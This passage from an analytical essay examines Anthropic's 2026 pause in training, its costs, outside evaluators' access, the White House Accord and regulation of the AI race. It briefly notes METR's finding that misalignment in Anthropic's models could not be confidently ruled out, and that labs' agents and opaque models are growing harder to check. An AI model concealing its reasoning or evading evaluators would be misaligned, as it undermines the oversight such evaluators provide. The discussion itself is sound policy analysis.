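Anthropic's revenue had grown 45% in one quarter. If all that growth depended on new models, and the delay pushed it back by a full six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than otherwise for as long as the growth lasted. This gives an idea of what a fast-growing company risks by waiting, but it is an extreme case, because Anthropic can keep winning customers with its existing models and will recover some of the lost time.

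Moving staff is more clearly a tradeoff. Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical employees indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. Nolan reports that this second group included several senior leaders. While they are securing the next model's weights, they can't work on improving it, whether or not they get on with Amodei.

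A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later training stages anyway. The release of two models in November makes this possible, and Amodei's essay alone can't rule it out. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause, and that faking one would badly damage Anthropic's reputation for a small gain.

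Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, but the longer-term pressure to move fast is strong. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Labs have to earn a profit on their share of that spending, and some of their customers could switch to open models that are cheaper to run.

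The delay suggests that competition limits the choices of a lab's leaders but still leaves them some. Anthropic was able to wait six weeks even though it was rarely more than a few months ahead of or behind its American rivals. That makes it harder to blame competition for small refusals, such as OpenAI's refusals of the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute, although OpenAI's position then was different from Anthropic's in 2026.

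Amodei and his colleagues chose the standard, will judge whether the company meets it, and can restart training when they like. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he and his colleagues would judge that too. No rule required them to be as cautious as they were, so they could choose to be less cautious next time.

### Can outside evaluators change the incentives?

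METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have people inside Anthropic with what the company calls "employee-like access". They could settle some of the doubts about the delay. If they can see the training schedule and inspect the company's security, they would know whether Anthropic had planned a gap anyway and whether it used the time well.

Access of this kind could also help rivals trust each other. In the race model, information about capability tends to make teams cut their precautions. But if one team could see that another was maintaining strong precautions, it could safely do the same. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would let teams escape the race's usual outcome, and warn that secrecy can undermine the trust such agreements need. Evaluators would help most if they told the public a lot about a lab's precautions but little about how close its rivals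 were to catching up.

METR has shown that an evaluator can criticise a lab that gives it access. In October 2026 it agreed with Anthropic that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The next month Anthropic delayed training, partly to improve alignment. METR's criticism may have contributed to the delay, though Amodei did not give it as a reason.

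If evaluators can only publish their findings, they can change a lab's incentives only by embarrassing it. That may work well on a company that sells itself as careful, and less well on one whose customers don't mind the findings. Mills also reports doubts about the evaluators' independence, because some have close ties to the industry and the AI research community shares investors and funders. Checking the labs is also getting harder, because they run thousands of partly autonomous agents and their models reveal less about how they reach an answer.

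### The White House Accord

The companies made wider commitments on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

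In the race model, a shared safety minimum could help a great deal, even when enmity is at its highest. If teams A and B must both keep a safety level of at least 0.8, A, the leader, can keep complete safety and still match B's best score. A no longer has to choose between winning and being careful, because B can't cut safety below the minimum.

The Accord is much weaker than that. It is voluntary, so a company that falls behind can drop its commitments, much as Anthropic dropped its promise in February. An internal safety team and an auditor can help show how careful a company is, but a company could have both and still launch too early. The government that sponsored the Accord also does not want to slow the race. Trump wrote in September that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not hold the technology back.

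Amodei wants legislation that could block a company from training or releasing a model above a certain capability level until its safety and security have improved to match. He prefers this to limiting the compute labs use for research, because such a law rewards companies for developing safer technology. The lab that finished its safety work first could also launch first.

Lifland prefers a compute limit. He supports giving the government the power to block dangerous models but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. A compute limit would slow labs down without requiring agreement on how safe a particular model is, though officials would still have to check how labs used their chips.

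American rules would not cover Chinese developers, which Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If a rival outside the rules took no precautions, team A would need an edge of 0.8 to keep to the minimum and still win. Amodei thinks the American lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he wants export controls to help preserve it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require a deal with China.
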